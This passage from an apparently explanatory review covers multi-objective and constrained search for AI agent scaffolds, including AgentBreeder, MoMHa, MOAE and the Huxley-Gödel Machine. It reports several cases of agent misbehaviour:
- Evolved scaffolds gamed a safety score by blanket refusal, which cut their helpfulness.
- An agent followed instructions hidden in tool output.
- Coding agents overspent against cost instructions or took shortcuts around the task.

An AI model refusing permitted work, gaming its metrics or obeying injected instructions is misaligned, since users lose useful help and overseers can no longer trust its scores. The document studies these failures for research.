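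| GPQA | Best seed scores | 32.4 ± 6.0 | 40.8 ± 5.6 | 87.2 ± 4.0 |
| | Most capable | 39.2 ± 5.6 | 52.0 ± 6.8 | 57.6 ± 6.4 |
| | Safest | 31.2 ± 6.0 | 95.2 ± 2.4 | 49.6 ± 6.4 |
| | Best overall | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 86.8 ± 4.0 |

The headline figure compares the "best overall" scaffold of each run with the safest seed:

- DROP: 86.0 / 40.8 = 2.11, a gain of 111%.
- MMLU: 84.4 / 40.8 = 2.07, a gain of 107%.
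- GPQA: 49.2 / 40.8 = 1.21, a gain of 21%.

The average is 79.4%, but no single run was close to it. In two runs the share of safe responses roughly doubled, rising by about 45 points, which is far too large a rise to be due to chance. In the GPQA run the share rose by 8.4 points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Comparing with the safest seed is a demanding standard, since the median seed scored only 26.0%. But the seeds' own scores are unstable. In a later experiment, Rosser and Foerster measured the share of unsafe responses from the same seeds on the same benchmark. Six of the seven came within about eight points of their earlier results. The seed that assigns a role to the model, which had been the least safe, rose from 18.0% to 53.6% safe responses, more than a sampling error of six points can explain.

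If this seed's correct score is 53.6%, it is the safest of the seven, and the average gain falls from 79.4% to about 37%. The GPQA scaffold would then be less safe than the seed. Another table, based on 500 items, includes a seed with a safety score of 55.6%, so the lower estimate of the gain is plausible.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites the headline 79.4% figure, without these details, as evidence that scaffold design matters for safety. The DROP and MMLU runs support that conclusion without the figure, even with the higher baseline, since both ended about 30 points above the safest seed on the same underlying model.

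### Whether capability held up

In the published abstract, Rosser and Foerster report the 79.4% gain "while maintaining or improving capability scores". The DROP run contradicts this, because the scaffold that produced its 111% safety gain scored 62.0 on DROP, 16 points below the best seed and lower than six of the seven seeds. The other two scaffolds behind the 79.4% figure beat the best seed by 2.4 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GPQA, but both differences are within the margin of error.

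Rosser and Foerster also highlight a 21% improvement on GPQA in their slides. This came from the run's most capable scaffold (39.2, compared with 32.4 for the best seed), not from the scaffold that counts towards the safety average. Its helpfulness was 57.6%, almost 30 points below the lowest seed's.

A fairer test of the joint claim measures capability and safety on the same scaffold. The most capable scaffold from each of the three runs scored at least as high on capability as the best seed, and its safety score was 5.6, 13.2 or 11.2 points above the safest seed's, depending on the run. The average relative gain in safety was about 25%, using the lower of the two baselines.

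The most capable scaffold in the DROP run is the most convincing individual result. It slightly beat the best seed score on each of the three measures. Those leads could be chance, but it gave safe responses 46.4% of the time, compared with only 25.8% for the seed closest to it in capability. Someone using that seed for reading comprehension could switch to this scaffold and get a much safer agent with no visible loss on the other two measures.

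### The scaffold that refused

The safest scaffold came from the GPQA run and scored 95.2% on safety, largely by refusing requests. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could learn to reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to anything outside their domain, and the judge counted every such reply to a harmful request as safe.

The two benchmarks made this strategy easy. A GPQA question requires a single letter, and the scaffold's code receives this format along with the question. SaladData requests call for longer, free-text answers. A scaffold can therefore answer the science questions as usual and refuse almost everything else. This scaffold scored 31.2% on GPQA, about the same as the seeds. Guessing among four options would score around 25%, so GPQA was also a weak check on whether the scaffold did anything useful.

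It may have helped that one of the instructions Claude could receive for changing a scaffold was to add a fail-safe that returns a default output when the agents detect unethical behaviour or harmful patterns. If the fail-safe triggers too often, the scaffold behaves much like one that refuses every unfamiliar request.

The problem showed up in the scaffold's helpfulness score, which was 49.6% on TruthfulQA, while every seed got at least 85%. The scaffold still answered about half of the questions correctly, so it had not refused everything, but it had become much less useful outside science. Rosser and Foerster say they added this check because some scaffolds had gamed the safety objective. Taking helpfulness into account, they name a different GPQA scaffold as the best overall, with 49.2% safety and 86.8% helpfulness, and use it to calculate the headline average gain. With the refusing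 scaffold, the average gain would have been 117%.

Leaving the refusing scaffold out of the headline was right, but measuring helpfulness doesn't guarantee that such a scaffold will be excluded. It still has the higher sum of the three test scores, 176.0 to 172.8, because its lead in safety outweighs its losses on the other two. Making helpfulness a third objective wouldn't have removed it from the Pareto front either, since no candidate can dominate the safest one. It would have remained a possible parent as long as it had the best safety score in its group. A safety score that also rewards helping with harmless requests, like MoMHa's, would have revealed its unhelpfulness during the search.

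Testing on held-out items does not guard against scaffolds that score well on safety by refusing. Yu and colleagues found that a variant of their coding agent had reached a perfect safety score on the search tasks through an artefact, and they judge security on tasks that played no part in selection, which catches a scaffold that has adapted to particular test items. But the refusing scaffold scored 95.2% on held-out items, because refusing works just as well on harmful requests the search has never used.

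TruthfulQA may also miss milder versions of the problem. The safest MMLU scaffold lost about ten points of helpfulness compared with the seeds, and it contributed 107% to the headline average. Some of its safety gain could come from refusing too much, but TruthfulQA can't test for this because its questions look nothing like the requests in SaladData. Testing the scaffold on harmless requests worded like SaladData's would show whether it recognises harm or just avoids a certain kind of prompt.

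### Whether adding safety improved capability

Rosser and Foerster also claim that searching on two objectives found better scaffolds than searching on one. They reran the search with capability as the only objective, again for 20 generations of ten scaffolds, and tested the resulting scaffolds on 500 items. On DROP, the most capable scaffold from this search scored 72.3, compared with 79.0 when safety was also an objective. On GPQA, the scaffold from the capability-only search scored higher, at 41.2 compared with 39.2.

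The two experiments also had different starting points, even though both used seeds from ADAS:

| Benchmark | Two objectives: best seed | Two objectives: best evolved | Capability only: best seed | Capability only: best evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 79.0 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 39.2 | 39.4 | 41.2 |

Before the search had changed anything, the best seed on DROP scored 7.6 points higher in the two-objective experiment than in the capability-only one. From these starting points, the two-objective search gained 1.0 point on DROP and the capability-only search gained 1.9. The two-objective search gained 3.8 points more than the capability-only search on MMLU and 5.0 points more on GPQA, but neither difference is larger than the sampling error.

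Rosser and Foerster suggest that a second benchmark gives the search a clearer signal about which scaffolds are good. That could happen if safety and capability both depended on some general quality, such as whether the code passes information between the agents correctly. But each search was run only once and the differences are small, so the results are equally compatible with no benefit.

The comparison also gives little evidence of how much the safety objective contributed to safety. When Rosser and Foerster removed that objective, they also removed seven instructions for making a scaffold safer, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight. The safety gains may come from those instructions, from selecting for safety, or from both. A search that kept the instructions but selected only on capability would separate the two effects.

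Capability-only searches sometimes produced fairly safe scaffolds. The three most capable scaffolds from Rosser and Foerster's capability-only runs averaged 47% on safety, compared with 51% for the most capable ones from the two-objective runs. The best scaffolds from ADAS, which also searched on capability alone, averaged 65%, and one reached 76.4%. Rosser and Foerster give no helpfulness scores for these, so some may also refuse too often. The clear advantage of the two-objective search was at the safe end of the front, where it found scaffolds that scored above 84% on safety.

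The effect of grouping is also unknown, because every version of the search used it. Testing it would require a version with one Pareto front for the whole population. Such experiments would be affordable, since the three two-objective runs cost about $600 in total, or roughly a dollar per new scaffold. Running each of them five times would cost less than testing ten candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and would also show how much the outcome varies between runs, which the published confidence intervals don't cover.

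### The run that rewarded unsafe answers

In another experiment, Rosser and Foerster reversed the safety score, so that the search favoured scaffolds that did well on DROP and gave more unsafe responses. They never told Claude to write unsafe scaffolds, because they meant the experiment to represent a designer who rewards harm by mistake. They ran it once, for ten generations.

The least safe scaffold gave unsafe responses to 81.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 76.8% for the least safe seed. The search took half as many generations as the safety runs, so Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones and that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's defences than strengthen them.

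The results don't support the claim that unsafe scaffolds are easy to find by search. Both scores have a margin of 4.8 points, so their intervals overlap from 76.8 to 81.6, and the difference could easily be chance. The DROP search that rewarded safety moved the safety score by 45 points in twice as many generations. The search for unsafe scaffolds had less room to improve, with at most 23 points left above the worst seed, but it gained only about a fifth of that. Unsafe scaffolds were easy to find mainly because the simplest seed was already unsafe.

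To compare the two directions properly, the researchers could count how many new scaffolds in each generation were clearly safer or clearly less safe than their parents. It would also help to run the same number of generations in both directions and to start from a seed with a safety score near 50%, which leaves about as much room for the score to rise as to fall.

Rosser and Foerster's second conclusion, that good task performance can hide a safety problem, is better supported. The least safe evolved scaffold scored 67.7 on DROP, close to the median seed, so its DROP score would not have revealed that it was unsafe. The step-by-step seed also scored 68.2 on DROP while responding unsafely to more than three-quarters of the harmful requests.

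But high capability did not require unsafe behaviour. The most capable scaffold from this run scored 75.0 on DROP, matching the best seed, and gave unsafe responses to 26.0% of the harmful requests. It was safer than all seven seeds, even though the search rewarded unsafe behaviour.

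## Setting safety as a requirement instead of a trade-off

AgentBreeder's Pareto fronts kept scaffolds that scored well on the task but poorly on safety, since no other scaffold beat them on both. A designer who would never use such a scaffold can set a constraint instead, such as a minimum safety score.

### What a limit protects and what it costs

A weighted sum lets gains in task score make up for losses in safety. Under MoMHa's search reward, a scaffold that gains six points of accuracy and loses five points of safety counts as an improvement. A constraint sets a minimum level of safety regardless of task score, which suits harms that no amount of task success makes up for, such as leaking patients' medical records. A constraint is also easier to specify, because most people could say how often they would tolerate a leak, but few could say how many solved tasks would justify one.

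*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through self-evolution with nothing protecting safety, and found that capability rose steadily while safety collapsed. Penalising unsafe outputs slowed both the collapse and the capability gains. Penalising changes to the small part of the network that produces refusals kept safety above 95% without slowing those gains. These experiments changed the models themselves, and both remedies were weighted penalties, so they are evidence for protecting safety, but not for using hard limits in particular.

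Hard limits can discard designs that would have led to better ones. AgentBreeder's safest seed gave safe responses to 40.8% of harmful requests, while its safest evolved scaffolds did so for more than 84%. Requiring at least 80% from the first generation onward would have rejected every seed and left the search with no parents.

A limit also gives no credit for safety above the threshold. With a minimum of 0.50, candidates scoring 0.51 and 0.99 are treated as equally safe, so one extra solved task decides between them. If safety and task score conflict, selection pushes candidates down towards the minimum. Candidates that score just above the minimum are also the most likely to have a true safety level below it, because a small measurement error is enough to lift them over.

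### Three rules, three choices

The crudest way to apply a constraint is to discard every candidate that violates it and generate another. The lecture notes *Constraint-Handling* (2010) call this the death penalty. It is simple and takes little computation, but if every candidate fails, the search has no information about which ones came closest to meeting the constraint.

Deb (2000), in *An efficient constraint handling method for genetic algorithms*, fixed this with a rule for comparing pairs of candidates. A candidate is feasible if it meets all the constraints.

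- If only one of the two is feasible, it wins.
- If both are feasible, the one with the better objective wins.
- If neither is feasible, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The rule never weighs an objective against a violation, so it needs no penalty weight. Deb showed how much that weight can matter by searching for a cheap welded beam that met five limits on its strength and dimensions. With a small penalty, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design after about 40,000 evaluations. With larger penalties, every run found one, but the best design was usually more than 50% worse than the optimum because copies of the first feasible design took over the population.

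Deb's rule favours feasible candidates just as strongly, so he combined it with a method for keeping them varied. On nine test problems, including the beam, this combination repeatedly got closer to the optimum than earlier published results. For agents, the rule also lets a search start with a safety test that needs little compute and skip the compute-heavy task test for any candidate that fails, because the search will never use that candidate's task score.

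The epsilon-constraint method picks one objective to optimise and turns each of the others into a limit, written ε. Lexicographic order ranks the objectives strictly, so a lower one counts only when candidates tie on everything above it. The five candidates on the front from the NSGA-II example show how the choices can differ:

| Candidate | Task score | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
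| H | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| J | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 |

- Deb's rule with a safety minimum of 0.50 chooses H, the best at the task among those that pass.
- The epsilon-constraint method, maximising safety with a task minimum of 0.65, chooses J.
- Lexicographic order with safety first chooses C.

The selections, H and J, differ only because the limit is on a different objective. With the same safety minimum, the epsilon-constraint method would also choose H, and Deb's rule would also rank the candidates that fail the minimum. Raising the task minimum from 0.50 to 0.80 selects each of the five candidates in turn. This also works where the front has a dent, so it can select candidates that no weighted sum would.

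Two recent systems set a minimum for usefulness and optimise safety. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) evolves scaffolds to minimise security risk while meeting a minimum level of task performance, and *SHE* (2026) raises a safety score under a similar constraint. This rules out the easiest way to look safe, which is to stop doing anything useful, as AgentBreeder's refusing scaffold nearly did. The drawback now applies to usefulness instead, because the search has no reason to improve it beyond the minimum.

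Lexicographic order is the strictest of the three and is often too strict. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so a safety lead of 0.001 would outweigh any difference in task score. Treating close scores as ties helps, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences of up to 0.015 count as ties, and three candidates have safety scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 and task scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, both on task score, but the first beats the third on safety. Keeping only candidates within 0.015 of the best safety score, then ranking them by task score, avoids this problem. The first two candidates remain, and the second wins.

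### MoMHa's four gates

In MoMHa, a new scaffold has to pass four gates before it can compete with the current best. Mukherjee and Tanjim put the cheapest ones first:

1. A code check rejects banned imports and function calls, such as those that open files or connect to the network. The list depends on the area. Scaffolds for mathematics, for instance, may evaluate expressions as code.
2. A mock run tries the scaffold on three dummy examples with a fake model that returns canned replies. This catches about 90% of malformed candidates in under a second, at no cost in model calls.
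3. A screening run uses the real model on the 50 search examples, with caps on tokens, calls and time.
4. A reward floor drops any candidate whose weighted reward is more than a small margin below the best so far.

About 30% of proposals get through. The fourth gate can't change which scaffold wins, because a candidate below the floor would also fail the later requirement to beat the best.

Only the code check is a safety requirement, and it covers what the scaffold's code could do to the computer running it. How the agent treats its users is part of the weighted reward, so a large enough gain in accuracy can still offset a loss of safety.

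The code check also shows how a hard limit can waste good work. When Mukherjee and Tanjim had GPT-5.4 write the scaffolds, it used a banned function, `getattr`, which reads a property of an object by name. Its scaffolds for mathematics and coding failed the check, so the system fell back on the baseline and scored about zero in both areas. In the illegal-activity area, where its code passed, it scored 0.709, higher than Claude's 0.530. Code can use `getattr` to reach forbidden functions indirectly, which is a reason to ban it, but harmless programs often use it too. MoMHa logs a rejection and moves on. Sending GPT-5.4 an error message that named the banned call might have saved the mathematics and coding searches.

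The staged version of MoMHa also limited lost accuracy to two points, a constraint too tight to achieve much. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it left room to save tokens only in text classification, where use fell from 521 to 164 per example. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 75% to between 2% and 6% in the versions that used fewer tokens, so it was right to reject them. But with 50 examples, each answer is worth two points, so an equally accurate scaffold could easily fail by getting two more answers wrong by chance.

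### MOAE's final rule

MOAE applies its main limits after the search instead of during it. Apart from the small tolerance on parents' task scores, a risky candidate can still become a parent, which avoids throwing away useful intermediate designs. At the end, Jiang and colleagues keep only the candidates that meet both conditions:

task score ≥ starting agent's task score

risk ≤ starting agent's risk

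They then rank these lexicographically by trajectory quality, safety and task score. If no new candidate passes, the system returns the starting agent's answer. The scores for one request, the trip with the $1,200 budget, show how the rule works:

| Candidate | Task score | Trajectory | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.650 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| Child 1 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.230 |
| Child 2 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
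| Child 3 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.300 |
| Child 4 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.230 |
| Child 5 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.300 |
| Child 6 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.200 |

All six children pass. Children 4 and 5 tie on trajectory, and child 4 wins because it is safer. Child 6 is safer still, but it loses on trajectory, which the rule compares before safety.

Child 4 is a good choice here, but the rule doesn't guarantee a good choice. It limits a candidate's risk to that of the starting agent, so the limit is loose when the starting agent is unsafe. This starting agent had followed instructions hidden in a tool's output, so its risk, and therefore the limit, was 0.900. A candidate with a risk of 0.900, a task score of 0.650 and a trajectory score of 0.981 would have passed and then beaten child 4.

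An absolute limit, such as a risk of at most 0.25, would close this gap. The starting agent in this example would fail that limit too, so the system would need a different fallback, such as declining the request or passing it to a person.

One advantage of comparing every candidate with the same starting run is that small losses can't add up. If each candidate only had to stay within two points of its parent, safety could fall by 20 points in ten generations without any step breaking the rule. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this problem "bio-creep".

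MOAE compares results from single runs, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so a child can pass because the first run was unlucky or because its own run was lucky. The rule prevents a decline in measured scores, but the chosen instructions may still be worse on average than the ones they replace.

### How repeated tries defeat a threshold

Noise is a bigger problem for a threshold when a search gets many attempts at it. Suppose the requirement is a safety score of at least 0.90 on 50 prompts, and an agent's true safety is 0.85. It passes if it handles at least 45 prompts safely. If the prompts are independent, the binomial distribution gives this a probability of about 0.22. The chance that at least one of 20 such agents passes is

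1 − (1 − 0.22)^20 ≈ 0.99

So a requirement that rejects this agent nearly four times out of five will almost certainly let at least one similar agent through. The table compares some remedies. These can also reject safe agents, so the last column shows the chance that an agent with a true safety of 0.95 passes.

| Requirement | One agent at 0.85 passes | At least one of 20 passes | One agent at 0.95 passes |
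|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on 50 prompts | 22% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.95 on 50 prompts | 1.4% | 25% | 54% |
| 0.90 on 500 prompts | 0.07% | 1.3% | over 99% |
| 0.90 on 50 prompts, then on 500 fresh ones | 0.015% | 0.3% | 96% |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 adds a safety margin without any new prompts, but it rejects almost half of the agents that are good enough. Using 500 prompts works far better but takes ten times as many responses. The method in the last row offers the best balance between accuracy and the number of responses. It tests all 20 agents on 50 prompts, then uses 500 prompts to retest the four or so that pass. This takes about 3,200 responses, compared with 10,000 for testing every agent on 500 prompts.

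These figures assume that the agents pass or fail independently. Variants of one scaffold tested on the same prompts tend to pass or fail together, so 99% is too high for 20 such variants. But a real search may test hundreds of candidates.

The fresh prompts also stop being fresh if the search keeps using them. A search that retests one candidate after another, and breeds from those that pass, has only moved the repeated tries to the second test. Wu and colleagues deal with this by giving the whole search an error budget, δ. Each confirmation test uses new data, drawn after the candidate is final, and test number k may wrongly accept a candidate with a probability of at most

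δ / (k × (k + 1))

With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the search runs. Wu and colleagues use this budget to check that a change improves on the current version, but it would also work for checking a safety minimum.

They tested the idea on a program for numerical integration, where they could calculate whether each change was a real improvement. When a change only had to pass a quick check on eight tasks to be adopted, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one that was not an improvement. This shows how unreliable repeated small tests are, but it is not the rate of harmful changes, because some of the adopted changes made no difference.

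The guarantee is expensive. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple version of the test, about 8,100 paired examples are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a true five-point gain on the first attempt, rising to about 13,100 by the tenth. Sharper tests need fewer examples, but running 8,100 coding tasks at the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices would cost more than $47,000 for a single candidate. Strict confirmation is more realistic for safety tests that need only one short reply per prompt, because they are much cheaper to run.

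Drawing new prompts at random from a fixed pool also keeps the guarantee valid, but only for safety on that pool. The guarantee holds only if the search cannot edit the test or the budget record. *Evolution Under Fire* likewise lets the search change the scaffold but not the evaluator.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies an error budget to an agent that adjusts its own scaffold. The agent keeps its current version when the evidence is unclear. The statistical parts are well established, but there is no proof that the whole system is safe. The agent might find and exploit any leeway the test leaves, and each edit it adopts changes the conditions under which the agent is judged.

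### Asking is weaker than requiring

Designers can also tell the model that writes the candidates what they want. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) used coding agents to improve other agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini, on five benchmarks. The prompt asked for a higher score "while keeping any increase in per-run cost minimal". The improved agents cost more to run than the originals on three benchmarks: editing spreadsheets, answering questions from Treasury documents and answering questions from web snippets.

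That is weaker evidence of disobedience than it seems, because the prompt also allowed extra spending that "clearly earns its keep". Scores on the spreadsheet benchmark rose from 0.277 to 0.694, and many users would pay more for that improvement.

In a stricter version of the instructions, Tsui and colleagues told the coding agents halfway through the budget to treat the score as a constraint and spend the rest of the budget cutting costs. Running the finished agents on a full test set cost $2.51 on average, more than the $2.37 under the original prompt.

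Costs did fall on the other two benchmarks, but mostly through shortcuts. In a simulated household, nearly all the coding agents working from the original prompt replaced the language model with a fixed program, which cut the running cost to almost nothing. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, most found ways to pick some answers from the structure of the options without calling the model. Agents with these shortcuts would also have passed a hard cap on cost, so a cost limit should be paired with a test of whether the agent can still do the job.

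In the same experiment, Tsui and colleagues enforced one limit, on the coding agents' spending, by metering it and ending a run when its budget was gone. Under the original prompt, average spending stayed within the $10 and $25 budgets on every benchmark, but at the $5 budget the largest average was $6.46. The researchers did not enforce a cap on the finished agents' running costs, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in scores would have remained under one.

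## When extra objectives make selection less short-sighted

Limits on safety or cost keep out agents that nobody would want to use. Researchers also add objectives to help a search find agents that are better at the task itself. A search that selects on one score can be short-sighted. It can breed from the current top scorer when a lower-scoring agent would have better descendants. It can get stuck at a design that no single change improves. It can also fit its agents to the test instead of the conditions in which people will use them.

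In older experiments on robots and small neural networks, well-chosen extra objectives helped evolutionary search deal with dead ends and new conditions. The leading remedy for picking the wrong ancestor still uses task score alone, but counts the results of an agent's descendants along with its own.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high task scores, on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at rewriting itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute this. They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-level metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score that the best member of its clade will reach, on average, by the end of the search:

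CMP(a) = expected value of the highest task score in the clade of a when the search ends

Nobody can know this value halfway through a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by all agents in the clade / tasks attempted by all agents in the clade

Suppose a search has tested agents P and Q, and two children of each, on 60 tasks per agent:

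| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 of 60 | 27 and 24 of 60 | 81/180 = 0.45 |
| Q | 24 of 60 | 33 and 36 of 60 | 93/180 = 0.52 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be almost twice as likely to choose P as a parent as Q, because P has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Q, because Q's children scored higher than Q, while P's children scored lower than P.

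The search picks parents by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a number from a probability distribution based on its clade's successes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest number. Agents with few results have wide distributions, so they still have a fair chance of being picked. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the search picks the leading agent more often.

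The search also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or run one more test on an existing one. It creates an agent only while the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each. If every agent got 60 tests, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. Promising agents get more tests, so they count for more in the clade's average, which moves the estimate closer to the clade's best score.

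To check whether task score predicts good descendants, Wang and colleagues compared the number each method uses to rate an agent with the best result that any of its descendants achieved. These are the correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each rating:

| Rating | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Task score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Task score, in Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
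| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41, while its lead on Polyglot grows. Wang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by leaving out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained its best descendant. But the clade estimate still uses results from the agent's other descendants, which the task score does not, and those results make it easier to predict how well the agent's lineage will do. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate depends only on its own tests. The method can therefore correct a bad choice of ancestor only after the search has produced and tested some of that ancestor's children.

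The gains in task score are small. Starting from the same agent and with 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. On Polyglot they reached 30.5% and 27.1%. Each gap is about two tasks, which could easily be chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine did use far less computing time, with 517 processor-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Part of that saving comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from how the search picks parents.

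A larger search, with 8,000 tests, raised the score on all of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. The winning agent also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks that the search had never used. These results show that the search works, but Wang and colleagues ran no rival method at this scale, so we can't tell whether judging by clade caused the gains.

CMP counts only solved tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with perfect knowledge of CMP could imitate an ideal Gödel machine, but the proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters. A designer could also pool safety results across a clade, the way CMP pools task results. Ten related agents with 15 safety tests each would give 150 results, enough to notice that a lineage is becoming less safe well before any one agent has been thoroughly tested.

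### Measuring the ability to improve

A clade's record mixes up two things, how good the ancestor's design was and how good the ancestor was at editing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, separate them by building agents from two editable parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both parts. To measure a meta agent's skill, the researchers freeze it and let it create up to k new task agents, starting from a given one. They pick the best of these on validation tasks and calculate

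imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent

They first evolved agents to review papers and to design rewards for training robots. They then had these agents build graders for Olympiad-level mathematics, a task the earlier searches had not included. The table gives the median imp@50 over five runs:

| Taken from the earlier searches | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
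| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that edits agents. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customised for the earlier tasks had an imp@50 of 0.00. They had scored 0.590 and 0.348 on those tasks, against 0.710 and 0.372 for the hyperagents, but neither difference was statistically significant. Agents with similar task scores can therefore differ greatly in their ability to improve. The comparison is imperfect because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents get their instructions on what to change from a fixed, hand-written step, which may have held them back on a new task.

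The imp@50 of 0.63 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the starting grader scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. When hyperagents kept rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds, those that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those that started from the earlier searches reached 0.640, which is not a significant difference. The earlier experience clearly sped up progress, but it may not have changed the final score.

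The hyperagent search still picks parents by task score and number of children. Selecting on imp@50 would take far more compute, since measuring it for one candidate means creating and testing up to 50 agents, half as many as in one of the original 100-round searches. A smaller k would take less compute, but it would favour meta agents that make quick gains, which brings back some of the short-sightedness. To choose which hyperagents to transfer, the researchers used a measure that needed no new runs. They took the largest gain that any of a hyperagent's descendants had made and discounted it by the number of generations it took.

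### Getting past a dead end

A search sometimes does better on the measure people care about when it is given a different one to optimize. One robot task in *Hyperagents* was to design a reward that would train a four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall does fairly well, and jumping does better. Rewarding height directly scored 0.348, while the evolved rewards, which almost always made the robot jump, scored 0.372.

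The same thing can happen with scaffolds. Suppose a coding agent gets a new tool for finding the right file, but its editor can't yet handle the tool's output:

| Scaffold | Right file found | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| New search tool | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| New search tool and matching editor | 0.85 | 0.70 |

If the search accepts a new scaffold only when it solves a higher share of tasks, it rejects the second scaffold and never reaches the third. If finding the right file is also an objective, neither of the first two scaffolds dominates the other, so the search keeps both and can add the matching editor later.

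Knowles, Watson and Corne named this technique multi-objectivisation in 2001. They showed that splitting one objective into several could remove dead ends from an artificial puzzle and improve the search in some small travelling-salesman problems, where the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

An extra objective helps only if it steers the search in a useful direction. In 2007, Brockhoff and colleagues analysed a mathematical problem with a flat stretch, where the original score stays the same and so can't guide the search. They proved that adding an objective could make the problem easier or harder, depending on the objective. In the scaffold example, an objective that rewarded opening as few files as possible would keep scaffolds that read little of the code, and the search would waste tests on their descendants.

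Extra objectives also matter less when the search already keeps weak candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine would store the second scaffold as a possible parent even without an extra objective. MoMHa replaces its current best only with a candidate that scores higher, so adding an objective could help it more.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that evolves programs by editing their code, can use several scores at once. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* guide recommends secondary or proxy metrics even when the user has only one goal. But Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* recommends using no more than three to five metrics. With more, the search spends most of its time on parent programs that do well on trivial or noisy metrics.

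The same guide warns that using separate scores for five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them, and reports that using their sum generalised better to unseen benchmarks. A plausible reason is that selection on separate scores keeps programs that excel on only one benchmark, whereas selection on the sum favours programs that do reasonably well on all of them. This practical advice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it means extra objectives can reduce one kind of short-sightedness and increase another.

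### A reviewer as a second objective

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly on agents. It starts from the Huxley-Gödel method, applied to hyperagents, and adds a second way to score a coding agent. The search still runs the benchmark's tests, but it also uses a reviewer agent, which evolves too, to judge whether each code change is good enough to accept. The search averages the success rates on the different jobs, which is a weighted sum with equal weights.

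On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best coding agent from the search with the reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the search that used only the tests. The two searches did about equally well until the tests-only search found its best agent. After that, only the search with the reviewer kept improving. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the agents in a search are strong enough, a fixed test no longer separates them, but a second opinion still can.

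The size of the gain is uncertain. Iacob and colleagues report scores for the two evolved coding agents at three levels of reasoning effort, and all six are multiples of 1/28. This suggests that the held-out set has 28 tasks, in which case the gain is only two tasks. On Polyglot the two searches were closer, at 71.7% and 69.9%, although the one with the reviewer used fewer tokens.

It is also unclear why the reviewer helped. A review takes one model call by default, while a test requires the agent to work through the whole task. The benefit may come from getting more measurements for the same money rather than from measuring something different. The search occasionally replaced its reviewer with a better one, which may also have helped. Running the search once with a fixed reviewer and once with the reviewer's budget spent on extra tests would separate these explanations.

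Adding an objective may take less effort away from the others when one edit can improve several. Here, 83% of the accepted edits on DeepSWE changed code that the coding agent and the reviewer shared, so a single edit could improve both. Fewer edits may improve both safety and task score. AgentBreeder compared one objective with two, but the results were too noisy to show whether selecting for safety also helps capability.

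### Rewarding unusual behaviour

A search can also escape a dead end by making varied behaviour an objective. Mouret and Doncieux (2012) compared several ways of encouraging such variety on three simulated robot tasks. Doing so substantially improved the search on all three, and methods that treated variety as a separate objective worked best. A generic measure of behavioural difference, which counts the points where two records of behaviour disagree, did at least as well as measures designed for each task.

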